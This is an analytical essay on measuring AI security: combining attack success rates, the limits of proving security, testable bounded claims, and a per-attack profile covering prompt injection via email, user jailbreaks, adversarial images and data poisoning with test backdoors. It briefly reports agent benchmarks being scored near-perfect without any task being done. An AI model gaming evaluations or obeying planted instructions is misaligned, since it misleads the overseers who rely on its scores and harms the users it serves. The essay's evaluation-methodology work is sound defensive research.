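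The price depends on who hears about the offer and whether they trust the company to pay. A criminal who could earn $1 million from a break might keep it secret instead of claiming the reward. The price can also fall without any change to the system, because better attack tools make it easier to break. To measure intrinsic security, the company would have to make the offer for a version of the system with its outside safeguards switched off, and few companies would want to expose that version to the public.

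### Choosing weights

A single score for several kinds of attack needs a rule for combining them. In the Software Engineering Institute's *Measuring and Comparing Robustness of ML Algorithms Under Adversarial Attack* (2017), a US research centre defines robustness against one attack as a ratio:

robustness = usefulness under attack / usefulness without attack

A classifier that always answers "cat" gets 10% of CIFAR-10 images right with or without an attack, so its ratio of accuracy under attack to ordinary accuracy is a perfect 1. The leading classifier on RobustBench, with 75.28% accuracy under attack and 93.6% ordinarily, scores 0.80. The ratio is therefore misleading unless it is reported with ordinary accuracy.

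To name the most robust of several algorithms, the Software Engineering Institute notes, someone has to reduce each one's results to a single statistic. It suggests a plain average, or one weighted by the importance or likelihood of each attack. Suppose three types of attack succeed against system A 2%, 40% and 10% of the time, and against system B 12%, 10% and 12% of the time:

| Way of combining the three rates | System A | System B | More secure |
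|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 17.3% | 11.3% | B |
| Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 | 6.6% | 11.8% | A |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 9.3% | 11.3% | A |
| Highest rate | 40% | 12% | B |
| At least one success if the attacker tries each type once | 47% | 30% | B |

(The last row assumes that the three attempts are independent.)

With the third weight held at 0.1, A ranks ahead of B once the first weight exceeds 0.67. The geometric mean favours A even with equal weights because it depends on ratios, and A's rate is a sixth of B's for the first attack but only four times B's for the second. The ranking would depend on the rule for combining the rates even if all the measurements were perfect.

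Weights have a clear meaning if the aim is to predict losses. If attackers make fᵢ attempts of type i each year, a share pᵢ of them succeed, and each success costs hᵢ, the expected yearly loss is

Σ fᵢ pᵢ hᵢ

But the frequencies and costs depend on the owner's circumstances. A hospital and a games company could use the same model and have different losses, so this number describes the risk of a particular use more than the system's intrinsic security.

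The frequencies may also change in response to the system's weaknesses. Suppose an owner chose the weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 because 80% of past attacks were of the first type. If attackers discover the type that succeeds against system A 40% of the time and all switch to it, their success rate rises from 6.6% to 40%. Against B, they could succeed at most 12% of the time by switching. The comparison with medicine doesn't hold here, because patients in a trial don't seek out the conditions in which a treatment fails.

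A calculation for one decision can still be useful. Let q be the share of inputs that someone attacks. The Software Engineering Institute shows that a defence is worthwhile when

benefit under attack > ((1 − q) / q) × cost without attack

An ordinary classifier might be 99.5% accurate on unaltered images and get nothing right under attack. Replacing it with RobustBench's leader lowers accuracy by 5.9 percentage points on unaltered images and raises it by 75.28 points on attacked ones. Overall accuracy therefore rises if attackers alter more than about 7% of the images. A photo library with almost no attackers would do better with the ordinary classifier, at least if every mistake is equally harmful.

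### Whether observation can show that a system is secure

Better weights wouldn't resolve a more general doubt about measuring security. Verendel (2009), in *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis*, surveyed attempts from 1981 to 2008 to represent security with numbers, and classified them by their assumptions and by how they had been validated. He found the validity of most methods "strikingly unclear", even though they borrowed techniques from economics, computer science and reliability theory. The indices proposed in 2024 also rely on established theories without any evidence that their scores track security.

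Herley objected in 2016 that although a successful attack shows that a system is insecure, no observation can show that a system is secure, because an untried attack might work. He also pointed out that, as a result, claims that a security measure is necessary can't be refuted, even if they're false. For example, to refute the claim that a model can't be secure without adversarial training, a critic would need a secure model that lacks it, and no test could establish that the model is secure.

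Formal models are the exception, since a certified radius does rule out every attack within its bounds, though no others.

The objection is strongest when "secure" is used without qualification. *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?* on the Shostack + Friends Blog compares security with health. It would be odd to represent a person's health with one correct number, but doctors usefully measure many aspects of it. The post also argues that a measure can be useful without being correct.

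A claim with stated limits can be tested. For example, a developer might say that fewer than 5% of people with a certain level of skill can make an email assistant leak an invoice within ten hours, with outside safeguards off. If 59 randomly chosen people of that kind try and none succeeds, the result supports the claim with 95% confidence, because a true success rate of 5% would produce no successes less than 5% of the time:

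0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%

One person working for 590 hours wouldn't provide the same evidence, because that person might miss an idea that others would have. The result also goes out of date when attackers get better tools. But unlike "this assistant is secure", it is a claim that a test could have refuted.

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) is more sceptical of measurement. It cites UC Berkeley researchers who obtained near-perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks for agents without completing a single task. It compares AI security in 2026 with software security in 1998, when the industry focused on one type of bug and on trying to break finished products. Software companies later moved towards assessing how developers work, and the Berryville Institute recommends similar assurance processes for AI.

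Good processes may well help, but researchers would have to measure how well the resulting AI systems resist attack to find out. Buyers also have to choose a system now, and without published results to compare, they will probably rely on price, reputation or the supplier's assurances.

### A profile of several measures

A developer could instead publish a profile, a set of results with a separate figure for each kind of attack. For an email assistant that also reads pictures, it might look like this:

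| Attack | Result to report | Conditions to state |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in an email | share of attacker goals achieved after 1, 10 and 100 attempts | tools available, safeguards off, judge's error rates |
| Jailbreak by the user | the same shares, and expert hours to the first universal jailbreak | testers' skill, pay and access to the model |
| Altered pictures | robust accuracy at several budgets | measure of distance and attacks used |
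| Poisoned training data | share of the data with a checked source, and success of test backdoors | number and type of poisoned examples |
| Ordinary software flaws | known flaws by severity, and time taken to repair them | amount of searching and who did it |

The last two rows are less direct evidence than the others, and a composite score would hide that difference.

MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* gives a practical reason for separate figures. In tests for its benchmark, which attack tactics worked, and how well, varied widely between systems. An average would hide the particular weakness that a developer needs to fix or a buyer needs to avoid.

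A profile can still rank some systems. If one system does better than another on every measure, it ranks higher under any set of positive weights. In Cisco's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 did better than GPT-5.4 against both single-prompt and conversational attacks, so it ranks higher whatever the weights. GPT-5.4 and Nova 2 Lite each did better against one of the two kinds of attack, so their order depends on the weights.

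Clear winners become rarer as a profile gets longer. If the measures were unrelated, the chance that one of two systems was better on all m of them would be

2 × (1/2)ᵐ

or 25% for three measures and about 3% for six. Real measures are probably related to some extent, which would make clear winners more common, but many pairs would remain unranked. A buyer would then have to decide which attacks matter most for the intended use. A single score makes that decision in advance, usually without knowing the use.

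A regulator could avoid weights by setting a maximum success rate for each type of attack. With a limit of 15%, system B in the example would pass. System A would fail because one type of attack succeeds against it 40% of the time, however well it resisted the others. The limit would also be partly arbitrary, and at 11% both systems would fail. Whatever the limit, every system would need to be tested under the same threat model, with the same number of attempts and the same quality of judging.
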